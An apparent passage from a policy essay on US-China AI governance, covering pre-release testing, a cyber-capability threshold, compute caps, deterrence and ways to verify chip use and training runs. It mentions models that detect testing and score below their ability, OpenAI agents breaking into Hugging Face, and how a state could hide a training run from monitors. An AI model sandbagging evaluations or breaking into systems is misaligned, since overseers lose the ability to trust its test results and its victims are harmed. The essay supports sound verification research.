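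ChinaTalk notes that the draft also made registration compulsory immediately, before the final list takes effect, which no earlier revision had done. Registration matters for safety because an official would learn of a covered export before it happened. The government could then require a test, though the draft's main purpose is to control technology that China considers valuable.

Chinese developers have already begun to limit what they release. Ding and Anderson report that Tencent and Moonshot reduced the offensive cyber abilities of their November models, Hy4 and Kimi K3.1 Pro, and that Alibaba released its latest flagship without its weights. Alibaba's decision is weaker evidence of caution than it looks because, according to Transpacifica, the company had already kept its best model closed in the spring, apparently for business reasons.

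Removing attack material from the training data is a useful precaution and a much smaller concession for a company than giving up open release. But the head of the Beijing testing group Fangcun AI calls the precaution imperfect, and a determined user may be able to train the missing skill back in.

#### Testing before release

MacCarthy proposes that a neutral standards body set tests for cyberattack, biological weapons and loss of control. Authorised auditors would certify the open and closed models that passed. The US could then require cloud companies and sites such as Hugging Face to check that foreign open models were certified before hosting them. If this rule applied only to foreign models, Beijing would reasonably call it protectionism, so it should cover American open models too.

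People could still download an uncertified model from a Chinese site. But the rule would matter to a Chinese company that wants American business customers, because few of those customers would build a product on a model that no major host would carry.

The tests would have to measure what a model can do once a user has removed its safeguards. Tech Policy Press' *Trump-Xi Summit in Beijing Should Make Shared AI Risks a Priority* cites an evaluation in which Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 was less reliable than American models at refusing to help make biological weapons. Refusal tests like this one are more useful for closed models.

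A developer could also sell access through its own servers for several months before publishing the weights. This would give testers and defenders time to find problems while the developer could still fix them. The developer would need enough chips to serve its customers during those months, so American chip controls make this precaution more expensive for Chinese developers.

### A cyber threshold, from test to dispute

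Suppose the two governments agree that no developer may publish a model, or offer it to the general public without safeguards, if it can carry out a serious network attack on its own. They would first have to set a measurable threshold, perhaps using a set of simulated attacks like The Last Ones, the 32-step British test that Kimi K3 completed once in ten attempts. The rule would apply to any model that completed a whole attack in at least 20 per cent of runs with its safeguards removed.

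The number of runs makes a big difference, because a model that succeeds sometimes can be lucky or unlucky:

| Runs | Successes needed to pass the threshold | Chance of missing a model that really succeeds 30% of the time | Chance of stopping a model that really succeeds 10% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2 | 15% | 26% |
| 50 | 10 | 4% | 2% |

With only ten runs, the rule would often stop a fairly harmless model. Fifty runs would be much more reliable but would take more time and compute.

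The governments would also need a test that both could see. Asia Society explains that the American benchmark created under the June 2026 executive order is classified because its thresholds could reveal what American agencies know about cyber operations. But if the test were shared, developers could train their models to do badly on it. To make this harder, the testers could keep a large stock of similar tasks and choose some at random each time. They would still have to watch for models that detect when they are being tested and score below their ability.

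If a new Moonshot model succeeded in 14 of 50 runs, or 28 per cent, Moonshot would have to keep the weights private. It could remove some of the model's hacking skill and test it again, sell access with safeguards, or lend it to companies that want to repair their own software. If the CAC enforced the rule, Moonshot would have little choice but to comply. CAISI cannot stop a release, so if an OpenAI model got the same result, the US would need a new law or would have to trust OpenAI to keep its word.

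Moonshot would also complain that the rule was harsher on Chinese companies. An American company that already sells a closed model with safeguards could continue much as before, while Moonshot would lose its usual way of reaching foreign users. Requiring a secure sandbox for internal use of any model above the threshold would make the rule fairer and would also address accidents like the Hugging Face break-in.

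The ban would need an end date. China Books Review suggests a "defensive catch-up period" when a model crosses a defined threshold above the state of the art, so that defenders can prepare. With a lag of four to eight months, rivals will soon have the same abilities, so a temporary ban on one model makes more sense than a permanent one. But this assumes that defenders can fix the weaknesses in time. Small hospitals often can't, and a few months may do very little to improve defenses against biological weapons.

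An honest mistake could easily lead to a dispute. Suppose a Chinese laboratory had recorded only 8 successes in 50 runs, so Moonshot published the weights, and American testers then recorded 14. Washington might accuse Beijing of cheating. But if the model's true success rate were 22 per cent, two honest laboratories' results would differ by six or more successes nearly one time in five by chance. The American testers might also have been better at getting the model to perform at its best.

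Developers can't withdraw model weights after releasing them, so the agreement should allow time for a challenge before release. The developer could report its test result, and the other government would have 30 days to ask for a repeat test. American and Chinese companies would dislike giving each other's testers an early look at their best models, so testers from a third country could run the repeat on the developer's own servers and report only the score.

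If China broke its promise, the US could retaliate by breaking its own, but that would mean releasing a second dangerous model. A safer penalty would be to make the offending company wait longer before its next release.

### Limits on compute, or a halt

Some researchers want to stop development well before anyone builds a system that could escape human control. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, sets out a draft treaty to do this. The treaty would ban training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP and require approval and monitoring for those between 10²² and 10²⁴. Developers could keep using existing models, but could not train them further with more than 10²³ FLOP.

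These limits are below what leading developers already use. They would prevent DeepSeek from repeating its V3.2 training run, which used about four times the maximum, and OpenAI from repeating its gpt-oss-120b run, which used about five times. Any cluster more powerful than 16 H100 chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to be in a monitored facility. Running at 40 per cent of their top speed, 16 H100s would need 18 days to reach 10²² FLOP and about five years to reach 10²⁴, so a small hidden cluster would be too slow for a large illegal run.

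The draft would also restrict research, which is probably its most controversial part. Without that restriction, better algorithms would gradually make the compute limit ineffective. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that algorithmic improvements cut the compute needed for a given level of capability by a factor of three each year. At that rate, after four years a permitted run of 10²⁴ FLOP would achieve what takes 8.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP today.

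The US and China would govern the agreement through an executive council that other countries could join later. The council could act only by consensus, so neither country could change the limits without the other's agreement. The consensus rule makes the plan more acceptable to China than rules written by a group of democracies, but it could also leave the council unable to respond to a new danger during a dispute over Taiwan.

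The idea has some public support. *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023) had already proposed a similar moratorium, and in late 2025 tens of thousands of people signed a call to prohibit superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it is safe. The Chinese scientists who signed the International Dialogues on AI Safety's calls for red lines endorsed something narrower, and would not necessarily accept a ban on most frontier training.

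Scher and colleagues acknowledge that neither government currently wants a halt, and that a halt would give up the American lead, impose large costs on industry and delay useful AI. They argue that even a 10 per cent chance of human extinction would justify it. Someone who thinks the risk is far smaller has little reason to agree, so the disagreement is mostly about how likely disaster is. They propose to begin with transparency and confidence-building and add stricter measures as political support grows, so the first steps would look much like those Sheehan recommends.

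### Deterrence without an agreement

The two countries might also restrain each other without signing anything. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) describes this as mutual assured AI malfunction, or MAIM. A country that tried to gain overwhelming power through AI would expect its rivals to sabotage the project with cyberattacks or, in the worst case, by bombing its data centres, so neither country would try. American and Chinese developers would make no promises to each other, but each government would have to stop its own developers from starting a project that the other country would attack.

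The proposal is attractive when trust is low because it does not depend on goodwill. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang say they are not calling for attacks. They compare their work to Cold War research on nuclear deterrence, which analysed the threat of nuclear war without recommending it, and they believe a carefully maintained threat could prevent escalation.

*Against racing to AGI* (2025) points out that the threat could become much more dangerous if developers protected their projects well against hacking and other sabotage, because only the threat of missiles would then remain. This form of deterrence would therefore work best if developers neglected security, but better security is desirable for other reasons, including to stop criminals from stealing a model.

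Deterrence also needs a clear line that both governments recognise. An attempted missile launch is fairly easy to identify, but a training run for a better chatbot may look much like one for a system meant to dominate rivals. A government only months behind might feel it had to decide quickly, on poor evidence. If officials in Beijing expected American sabotage, they might blame Washington for an accidental crash like those that Kimi K3 caused during its own training.

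## Could either side check that the other was complying?

The United States and China could already check whether the other was following a rule about published models. Each could probably also spot a very large data centre on the other's territory, but neither could yet prove that it had no secret training run. The methods that might prove this exist mostly as designs and small pilot projects. Udinmwen's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026) reports that the two governments have not explained how their Shenzhen understanding on military AI would work in practice.

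### The price of letting inspectors in

An agreement to limit weapons saves both sides money, yet states rarely make one. In *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, Coe and Vaynman (2019) argue that the usual explanation, that each side fears the other will cheat, is incomplete, because a state that wants to prove its honesty can let inspectors in. But inspectors who confirm that a base contains no banned weapons may also learn how to attack it. Inspections therefore have to reveal enough to expose cheating without making the inspected side easier to defeat.

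Iraq obstructed the most intrusive inspections after the 1991 Gulf War. Coe and Vaynman argue that Iraq did this because it feared the US would use the findings to help overthrow Saddam Hussein, and that it was not hiding weapons. Between the world wars, the most successful arms agreement limited only large warships, which spies could count without anyone's permission. Most Cold War agreements also covered weapons that each side could monitor from outside.

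Their mathematical model suggests how much detection an agreement needs. In each period, a state can secretly try to build a forbidden weapon at a cost *k*, and it succeeds with probability λ. If it fails, the other side notices the attempt with probability τ. *S* is the largest reward the other side can afford to offer for compliance, and the state loses it if its cheating comes to light. *G* is what the weapon would gain it. Leaving out the discounting of future payoffs, the state can be persuaded to comply if

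[λ + τ(1 − λ)]*S* ≥ λ*G* − *k*.

If λ = 0.1, *S* = 10, *G* = 50 and *k* = 1, cheating is worth 0.1 × 50 − 1 = 4. To deter it, the other side must notice at least a third of failed attempts. If *G*, the value of the weapon, is 100, it must notice 89 per cent. Above 110, even certain detection would not deter cheating. Governments that expect superintelligence to bring lasting dominance would therefore need much more intrusive inspection than governments that see AI as one important industry among several.

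Inspecting AI carries a risk that inspecting missiles did not, because an inspector with full access to a developer's servers could copy its best model onto a few hard drives. A rival could also use a complete list of data centres to choose which buildings to sabotage. China has another reason to be reluctant, because inspectors would find smuggled Nvidia chips and Washington could use the evidence against their owners. A Chinese developer that kept every promise about AI might therefore still shut inspectors out, much as Iraq did with weapons inspectors.

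Better technology does not automatically solve this, because small satellites and AI can improve espionage as well as the monitoring of agreements, as *Better Monitoring and Better Spying* (2021) explains. The more promising approach is to limit what the inspector learns. Dong, of Tsinghua University, writes in *Safety of AI needs proof, not promises* that cryptography can already prove that something happened without revealing a model's weights or data. Harack (2026) also argues in *AI Verification* that states and companies could make their promises credible without exposing their secrets.

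### How big is a secret training run?

Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, divide the task into four checks:

1. The declared models and their outputs came from the computing work that the developer describes.
2. Those models have the required properties, such as a low score on a hacking test.
3. Known data centres are not doing undeclared work.
4. Nobody has a hidden data centre, or a large number of scattered chips that could do the same job.

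A cheat will look for the weakest check. Excellent inspection of known data centres is worth little if nobody searches for hidden ones.

That search is easiest when the forbidden activity is very large. A training run of 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, for example, would use about 120 times as much computation as DeepSeek V3.2's. A chip that performs 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second, roughly an H100 at 40 per cent of its top speed, performs about 3.5 × 10²¹ in 100 days, so completing the run in that time would take about 145,000 chips. If each chip uses 1.4 kilowatts, including its share of the servers and cooling, the site would need about 200 megawatts.

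A site of that size needs heavy electrical and cooling equipment, which is visible in satellite images. Epoch AI used such images to estimate the capacity of Huawei's data centre in Inner Mongolia at 81,000 H100s, enough to finish the run in about six months. Electricity records can also show when a site is busy. But neither source can show whether the chips are training a forbidden model or answering customers' questions. Baker and colleagues treat satellite images as a supplement to stronger methods.

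### Counting chips and locating them

Under a chip registry, the manufacturer would record each chip's identity at the factory, and every later owner would report its location. Inspectors would then need a way to confirm those reports without visiting every building.

They could check roughly where a chip is by timing its reply to a signal. A server at a known place sends the signal, and the chip replies with a message that only it can sign. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres in a millisecond, so each millisecond of the round trip allows at most about 100 kilometres of distance. If a chip answers a server in Singapore within 5 milliseconds, it could be in Kuala Lumpur but not in Shenzhen, some 2,600 kilometres away. The owner can make the chip seem further away by delaying the reply, but cannot make it seem nearer. GPS would be more precise, but its signals are too weak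 to get through data-centre walls and are easy to fake, as Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* explains.

The method fails if someone extracts the chip's secret key and uses it to respond from another computer. If a chip stops responding, a smuggler may have it, or its owner may have unplugged it for repairs. The method also can't show that a developer in Beijing is renting a chip located in Malaysia.

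*Location Verification for AI Chips*, by the American think tank IAPS, recommended combining these checks with a central registry. IAPS expected the location system to cost less than $1 million to set up and run for several years. *Tracking AI Chips*, a September 2026 study by Georgetown University's CSET, is more cautious. It calls the cost feasible but "non-trivial" and says the method's shortcomings have received too little attention. It still describes location checks by signal, with physical inspections to follow up suspicious results, as the best option available, although they would give investigators leads rather than proof.

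Others doubt that tracking the location of chips would work. Tech Policy Press' *Why Tracking the Location of AI Chips Is a Mirage* says real-time tracking is not feasible at scale, because chips sit inside servers that pass through several owners. In March 2026 the US semiconductor industry's trade association called the tracking requirements of the Chip Security Act, a bill before Congress, "new, untested, and potentially infeasible", according to Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026).

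Nvidia belongs to that association, but its representatives reportedly told Bill Foster, a congressman who sponsors the bill, "yeah, of course we can do this". They put nothing in writing, and Infobae's *Nvidia dijo en privado a un congresista que sí puede rastrear* (2026) notes that Nvidia has not confirmed his account. But Nvidia's actions support it. On 30 November the company said it would require some foreign cloud companies to use Fleet Intelligence, its tool for checking chips' identity and location. CBS News' *Nvidia expands chip export controls and tracking as Jensen Huang faces lawmakers* reports that the tool already covers more than 100,000 processors. So tracking at a useful scale looks possible, at least where the owner cooperates.

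Owners of smuggled chips will not cooperate. Huang told senators on 3 December that Nvidia's chips reach China through its customers' customers or buyers further down the chain, ABC Color's *China se opone a politizar la tecnología tras comparecencia de Huang* (2026) reports. Nvidia's sales records therefore cannot give an accurate starting count. ChinaTalk's lowest estimate of the smuggled chips in China, 194,000 H100-equivalents, exceeds what the example run needs. These chips are probably spread in small numbers among many owners, but a determined state could gather them.

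### Inspecting the data centre

Inspectors could check a random sample of servers at a declared site instead of examining every chip. The example run's 145,000 chips would fill about 18,000 servers with eight chips each. If the owner had secretly removed 1 per cent of the servers, inspectors who checked 300 server positions at random would have a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one missing.

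*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) considers inspections usable now. It cites Wasil and colleagues, who thought inspections needed some more research but no fundamental breakthrough. The main drawback is labour, since inspectors cannot be everywhere all the time. A cheaper variant is a live video tour in which a remote auditor tells the staff where to point the camera. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) rates such tours as relatively established, but uses the word "novel" for audits of how much computing power a cloud company gives each customer.

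The usual precedent for verification is the International Atomic Energy Agency, which checks that countries do not divert nuclear material to weapons. Its inspectors can take environmental samples, because work with uranium leaves particles behind. A training run leaves nothing comparable once the developer has deleted its records, so an inspector who arrives a week late may find the right number of chips but no evidence of how they were used.

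### What were the chips doing?

In 2023 Yonadav Shavit proposed training records that an outsider could check afterwards, and Baker and colleagues build on his work. During training, the developer saves a copy of the weights at regular intervals and gives the verifier a short digital fingerprint of each copy and of the data and code. The fingerprints reveal almost nothing about the files, but they stop the developer from substituting different ones later. The verifier then picks some intervals at random, and a secure computer that both sides trust repeats the training from one saved copy to the next. If the results match the saved copies, the record is probably accurate.

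Suppose the record of the example run has 10,000 intervals and the verifier repeats 50. The verifier will almost certainly catch a developer that has falsified 10 per cent of the record, but the chance falls to about 40 per cent if only 1 per cent is false. Repeating even 50 intervals takes 2.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP, which would occupy 1,000 H100s for 72 days, so the trusted computer would have to be a substantial data centre.

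The results will also rarely match exactly, because chips that add the same numbers in a different order can round them differently, and the small errors accumulate. The verifier therefore has to tolerate some difference, which a cheater could exploit. Baker and colleagues list testing for data and code designed to do this as an unsolved research problem.

An accurate record of one run does not rule out a second run on the same chips. To find one, the verifier could measure the site's power use, estimate how much work the chips did, and subtract the declared work. If the example site did 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP but the developer declared only 4 × 10²⁶, the missing 10²⁶ would be enough to train V3.2 about 24 times. But the developer could account for the gap by saying that its chips had run at 32 per cent of their top speed rather than 40. To check that claim, the verifier would need to know how efficient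 that particular training run should have been, which is much harder than measuring power use.

#### Limits and taps on the network

Chips that train a large model together must exchange far more data than chips that answer users. Inspectors could therefore limit training by allowing only slow connections between groups of servers. The weights of a trillion-parameter model, at two bytes each, take up 2 terabytes. Sending them once over a link of one gigabit a second takes almost four and a half hours, while sending a written answer takes a tiny fraction of a second. This limit needs no new chips, but inspectors would have to make sure that nobody added another cable.

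A network tap, which copies the data passing between chips, allows a more exact check. A secure computer compares the copied data with the work the developer declared. Baker and colleagues think engineers could add taps to existing data centres, though the strongest versions would need redesigned equipment around the chips. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes recording traffic only where a data centre connects to the outside world. This connection is simpler to monitor, but the method supplies raw evidence for later analysis and does not detect hidden data centres.

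Practical work has begun on a very small scale. The engineering firm Amodo is building a pilot that combines network taps with repeated computation on one rack of H200s. Lucid Computing has H100 servers that a government-funded team tries to cheat, publishing both its failures and its successes. *AI Verification is needed for the US & China* describes both projects, but it is an appeal from a company that would sell the technology. Even if the pilots succeed, verifying one rack would still be far from verifying 18,000 servers whose owner is trying to deceive the inspectors.

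#### Devices inside the chip

A chip could keep a signed record of its work. Many chips already have some of the necessary features, such as secure boot, which checks that a chip starts with approved software. Baker and colleagues think this approach could eventually leave the smallest margin of error, because the record is made where the computation happens. It is also the hardest approach to trust, because each government would have to believe that the other country's chipmaker, Nvidia or Huawei, had not built in a backdoor.

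Some proposed devices would also block forbidden work, so they would enforce an agreement as well as verify compliance. But whoever controlled the devices could shut down a rival's AI industry in a crisis. Baker and colleagues suggest requiring several parties to approve any such action. Older chips without secure features might need replacing, which would take years and be expensive for both countries.

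### Asking the people who work there

A secret frontier project needs engineers, technicians and managers, any of whom might reveal it. Baker and colleagues consider whistleblower programmes and interviews to be among the methods closest to ready, and say each state can spy without the other's permission. None of these methods needs new hardware, but how well they work depends on how many people know about the violation and how loyal they are.

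If 200 people know about a violation and each has an independent 1 per cent chance of reporting it, there is an 87 per cent chance that at least one will. If only 20 know, the chance falls to 18 per cent. Many people can work on a large training run without knowing that it breaks an agreement, so the smaller number may be more realistic.

Relying on witnesses would probably expose American cheating more reliably than Chinese cheating. In July 2026, more than a thousand employees of frontier companies signed a public warning about their own industry, while Colville doubts that even the victim of an AI accident in China would be free to speak. An agreement could offer witnesses asylum, but Beijing would see that as help for defectors. Both countries would have to rely on spies to detect violations that witnesses didn't report, and neither would want to show the other its evidence.

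### How a cheat could make the run smaller

The example run is easy to notice because it uses 145,000 chips in one place for 100 days. A developer can change each of those conditions:

| The hidden run | Chips at each site | Power at each site |
|---|---|---|
| One site, 100 days | 145,000 | 200 MW |
| One site, one year | 40,000 | 55 MW |
| Ten sites, 100 days | 14,500 | 20 MW |
| One site, 100 days, two years later | 16,000 | 22 MW |
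| Ten sites, one year, two years later | 440 | 0.6 MW |

The last two rows assume that better algorithms cut the computing needed to a third each year, the rate Scher and colleagues cite. A 20-megawatt site could pass for an ordinary data centre or factory, and a 0.6-megawatt site could fit inside an office building.

The table understates some of the difficulties of cheating. Distant sites exchange data slowly, so the developer would have to coordinate them less often and would probably lose efficiency. Ten sites also need more staff, so more people could reveal the run. A one-year run may finish after rivals have built better models.

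The available methods suit high compute limits much better than low ones. Baker and colleagues designed theirs for work that uses thousands of advanced chips for months. The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues sets a far lower limit of 10²⁴ FLOP, which 1,000 H100s could reach in about a month. Ordinary gaming processors may be another gap. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026), which classifies ways to enforce a compute limit, leaves them out and says further research is needed to determine whether they matter.

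Training can also look like normal use. In reinforcement learning, a model spends much of its time producing attempted solutions, and the developer adjusts the weights to favour the good ones. While producing attempts, the chips behave much as they do when serving customers. A developer could also generate the training examples in an inspected data centre and do the final training in a small hidden one. A rule that inspected chips may only answer questions would not catch this. False alarms are likely too, though Coe and Vaynman's model leaves them out. An honest company that suddenly gains many users might look like one that has started a secret training run.

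### Published models and secret ones

Anyone can check what a published open-weight model can do. CAISI ran DeepSeek V4 Pro on its own servers, so DeepSeek could neither see the questions nor substitute a safer model. A Chinese laboratory could test an American open-weight model the same way. A model may still detect that it is being tested and perform below its ability, but the testers can keep testing it for as long as they like.

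An outsider can learn less from the weights about how the developer trained the model. Training takes roughly six operations per active parameter per token of data, by a common approximation, so a model that uses 100 billion parameters and was trained on 20 trillion tokens would need about 1.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP. An outsider can count the parameters but not the tokens. If the developer claimed to have used only 10 trillion tokens, its declared training compute would be half the real figure.

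Closed models are harder to check, because the tester sees only the answers the developer's servers return. Baker and colleagues warn that a dishonest developer might recognise the tester's account and send its questions to a different model. Public tests also miss everything a company or an army runs privately.

Secret internal models are the hardest to check and may be the most dangerous. The OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face, for example, were not part of a product that a foreign tester could have examined. Brundage (2026) concludes that outsiders cannot reliably judge whether leading developers' safety and security claims are accurate. The UN's *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) finds that rules in the EU, the US and China require developers to report on themselves, and says this cannot replace outside checks.

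The two sides could use a sealed test for an internal model that the developer has declared. The developer would bring the encrypted weights to a computer that both sides trust, the testers would bring their questions, and only the score would come out. A fingerprint of the weights would let inspectors confirm later that the developer was using the tested model. None of this helps with an undeclared model, which inspectors could find only by accounting for the chips.

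### What could they check now?

MIRI's *Summary* (2026) says governments need to know where the chips are, how people use them and what the resulting models can do. The third is the easiest to check if the model is public, and the second is the least developed:

| Claim | With today's tools | What would make the check stronger |
|---|---|---|
| A published open-weight model lacks a dangerous ability | Yes, by testing it | Better tests |
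| There is no undeclared 200 MW data centre | Probably, with satellites and spies | Electricity and construction records |
| The declared chips are still in the building | Yes, by inspection | Location checks between visits |
| A declared training run stayed below a limit | Partly, with the developer's help | Trusted computers, power sensors and network taps |
| Inspected chips did no secret training | Not reliably | Taps or secure features in the chips |
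| There is no secret run spread over small sites | No | A nearly complete count of chips |

Ben Harack and his co-authors similarly distinguish, in *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025), between agreements that could rely on existing hardware and those that would need major investment. *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026) also finds that the methods vary in maturity. The paper matters partly because researchers from China, the US and Britain wrote it together, and a trusted device would require the same kind of collaboration.

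Using several detection methods makes a violation harder to hide. If six independent methods each had a 30 per cent chance of exposing a violation, a state would have only a 12 per cent chance of evading them all. But the methods may fail together. A state that restricts a project to a few loyal people weakens interviews, whistleblowing and espionage at once.

The checks also have to be quick. The example run takes 100 days, so inspectors who visit every six months could miss it. Even monthly visits would leave only about ten weeks to settle a dispute before the model was finished. IFP, an American think tank, recommended in August 2026 that the US use its AI dialogue with China to prepare verification measures. Starting early makes sense even without an agreement, because the equipment has to be built and tested before either government can install it in a crisis.

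### How chip controls help and hinder

The supply chain for advanced chips is unusually easy to monitor because so few companies make the best processors and memory. A registry could count most new chips before they leave a handful of factories. Export controls have already given American officials and companies experience in tracking chips after a sale. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* argues that these checks could serve as a trial for later international agreements.

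In November the US and nine other countries promised to work together against the theft and smuggling of AI technology, according to VOA's *US, nine partners sign SI supply chain accord ahead of Trump-Xi meeting* (2026). Singapore signed, but Taiwan and Malaysia did not. China's Foreign Ministry objected to exclusive groupings of this kind, so Beijing would be unlikely to accept this group as a neutral inspector.

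Export controls also make chips harder to count. Nvidia would have a record of chips it sold legally to China, but smugglers leave false records or none. A separate Chinese chip industry creates a larger gap. Huawei is expected to produce the equivalent of about 880,000 H100s in 2026, enough for six runs like the example. American officials cannot count those chips from TSMC's or Nvidia's records. Inspectors would need access to SMIC's factories, or perhaps to the makers of the scarce memory that limits Huawei's production. In return, Beijing could fairly ask to count the much larger number of chips going to American companies.

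Washington also cannot rely on new Nvidia sales to bring trackable chips into China. Global Times' *China reiterates stance on US export controls after Trump’s chip remarks* reports that Nvidia has stopped shipping even its licensed H200s there. An agreement would depend on China adding tracking devices to the Nvidia chips it already has and to its own chips.

Beijing has reason to distrust such devices. Fortune (2025) reported that the CAC summoned Nvidia in July 2025 and complained that someone could track the H20 and turn it off remotely, which Nvidia denied. Xinhua's *China's cyberspace watchdog summons Nvidia over H20 chip security risks* (2025) linked the summons to calls by American lawmakers for tracking functions in exported chips. Two weeks after the summons, SiliconANGLE's *US government placing trackers in AI server shipments* (2025) relayed a Reuters report that American authorities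 had hidden tracking devices in some server shipments. In *Andrew Lohn Testimony* (2026), Lohn told an American commission on China that Beijing may also fear depending on technology that a foreign power could cut off in a conflict.

American lawmakers disagree about how far to go. The Chip Security Act would require location checks. It was still a proposal in early December, according to The Standard's *Nvidia faces new congressional push to curb China's access to AI chips*. CAIS Action Fund's *The Chip Security Act* points out that, under the bill's text, it may not be read as requiring a "kill switch". But Foster plans a stricter bill next year under which an advanced chip would have to confirm its licence before it could operate, Infobae reports. Beijing could reasonably see that as the remote shutdown it complained about in 2025.

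A device for verifying an agreement would have to be developed differently. Both countries could design it openly, build it in factories that both could inspect, and take random samples apart to look for hidden functions. In 1988, American and Soviet scientists measured nuclear explosions at each other's test sites to compare their monitoring methods, while their countries still aimed thousands of warheads at each other. A similar experiment with a few racks of AI chips would reveal few secrets and could begin while the export controls remained in force.
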